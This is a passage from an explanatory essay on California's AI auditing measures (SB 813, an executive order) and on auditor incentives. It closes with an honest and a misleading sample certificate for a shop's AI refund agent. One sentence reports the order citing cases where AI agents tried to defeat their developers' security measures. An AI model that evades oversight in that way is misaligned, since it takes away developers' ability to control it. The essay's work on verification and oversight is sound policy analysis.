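SB 813 adds a voluntary state designation for "independent verification organizations", which must demonstrate expertise in AI risks. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI model, an audit under this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the effect of that phrase unclear. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because California would be creating its own rules while national and international standards are still developing.

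Newsom sped up the work nine days after signing. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to recent cases in which AI agents tried to defeat their developers' security measures. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027.

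None of the independence rules that Mondaq lists stops a company from choosing and paying its own auditor. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this arrangement rewards lenient verifiers. It proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. That would be a stronger incentive than AIUC's commission, but it would not cover harms that never lead to claims.

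### An honest certificate and a misleading one

If the refund agent passed every step of the assessment, the certificate could read:

> This certificate covers the refund agent on the shop's website, with policy version 14 and refund service version 3.2, as we examined them on 30 November 2026. The agent can only read the signed-in customer's orders, request refunds on them and write replies to that customer. Without staff approval, it can't cause total refunds of more than $100 on one order or unapproved refunds of more than $150,000 in one day. Every refund goes to the card that paid for the order. These limits hold whatever the language model produces, provided the login system identifies customers correctly, the order records are accurate, only the refund service can use the payment key, and the operating system, database and payment provider work as documented. We did not assess whether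 customers deserved their refunds, whether the agent wrongly refused any, whether its replies were accurate, or how carefully staff approved large refunds. This certificate expires on 30 November 2027. It becomes void earlier if the shop adds or changes a tool, widens a permission, changes the refund service, gives anyone else the payment key, or finds a payment the policy engine did not allow. A new language model does not void it unless the model comes with its own tools.

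The exception at the end covers tools that the provider runs on its own servers, out of the policy engine's reach. The shop must also report the events that void the certificate, and it may be reluctant to do so. Nightly tests that send their results directly to the assessor would make some of those events harder to hide.

A misleading certificate might be much shorter:

> Independent experts have certified our AI refund agent as safe and secure. In more than 5,000 simulated attacks, it never issued an unauthorised refund.

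The second sentence could be true. "Unauthorised" covers only what the policy forbids, so a $64 refund to someone who lied about a cracked kettle doesn't count. The text doesn't name the version of the model used in the attack tests, and the provider may since have replaced it. "Safe" suggests the agent treats customers properly, which the tests didn't measure. The shop's insurer could use the longer certificate to calculate the most the agent could pay out in a day without approval, but the shorter one gives no figure for that.
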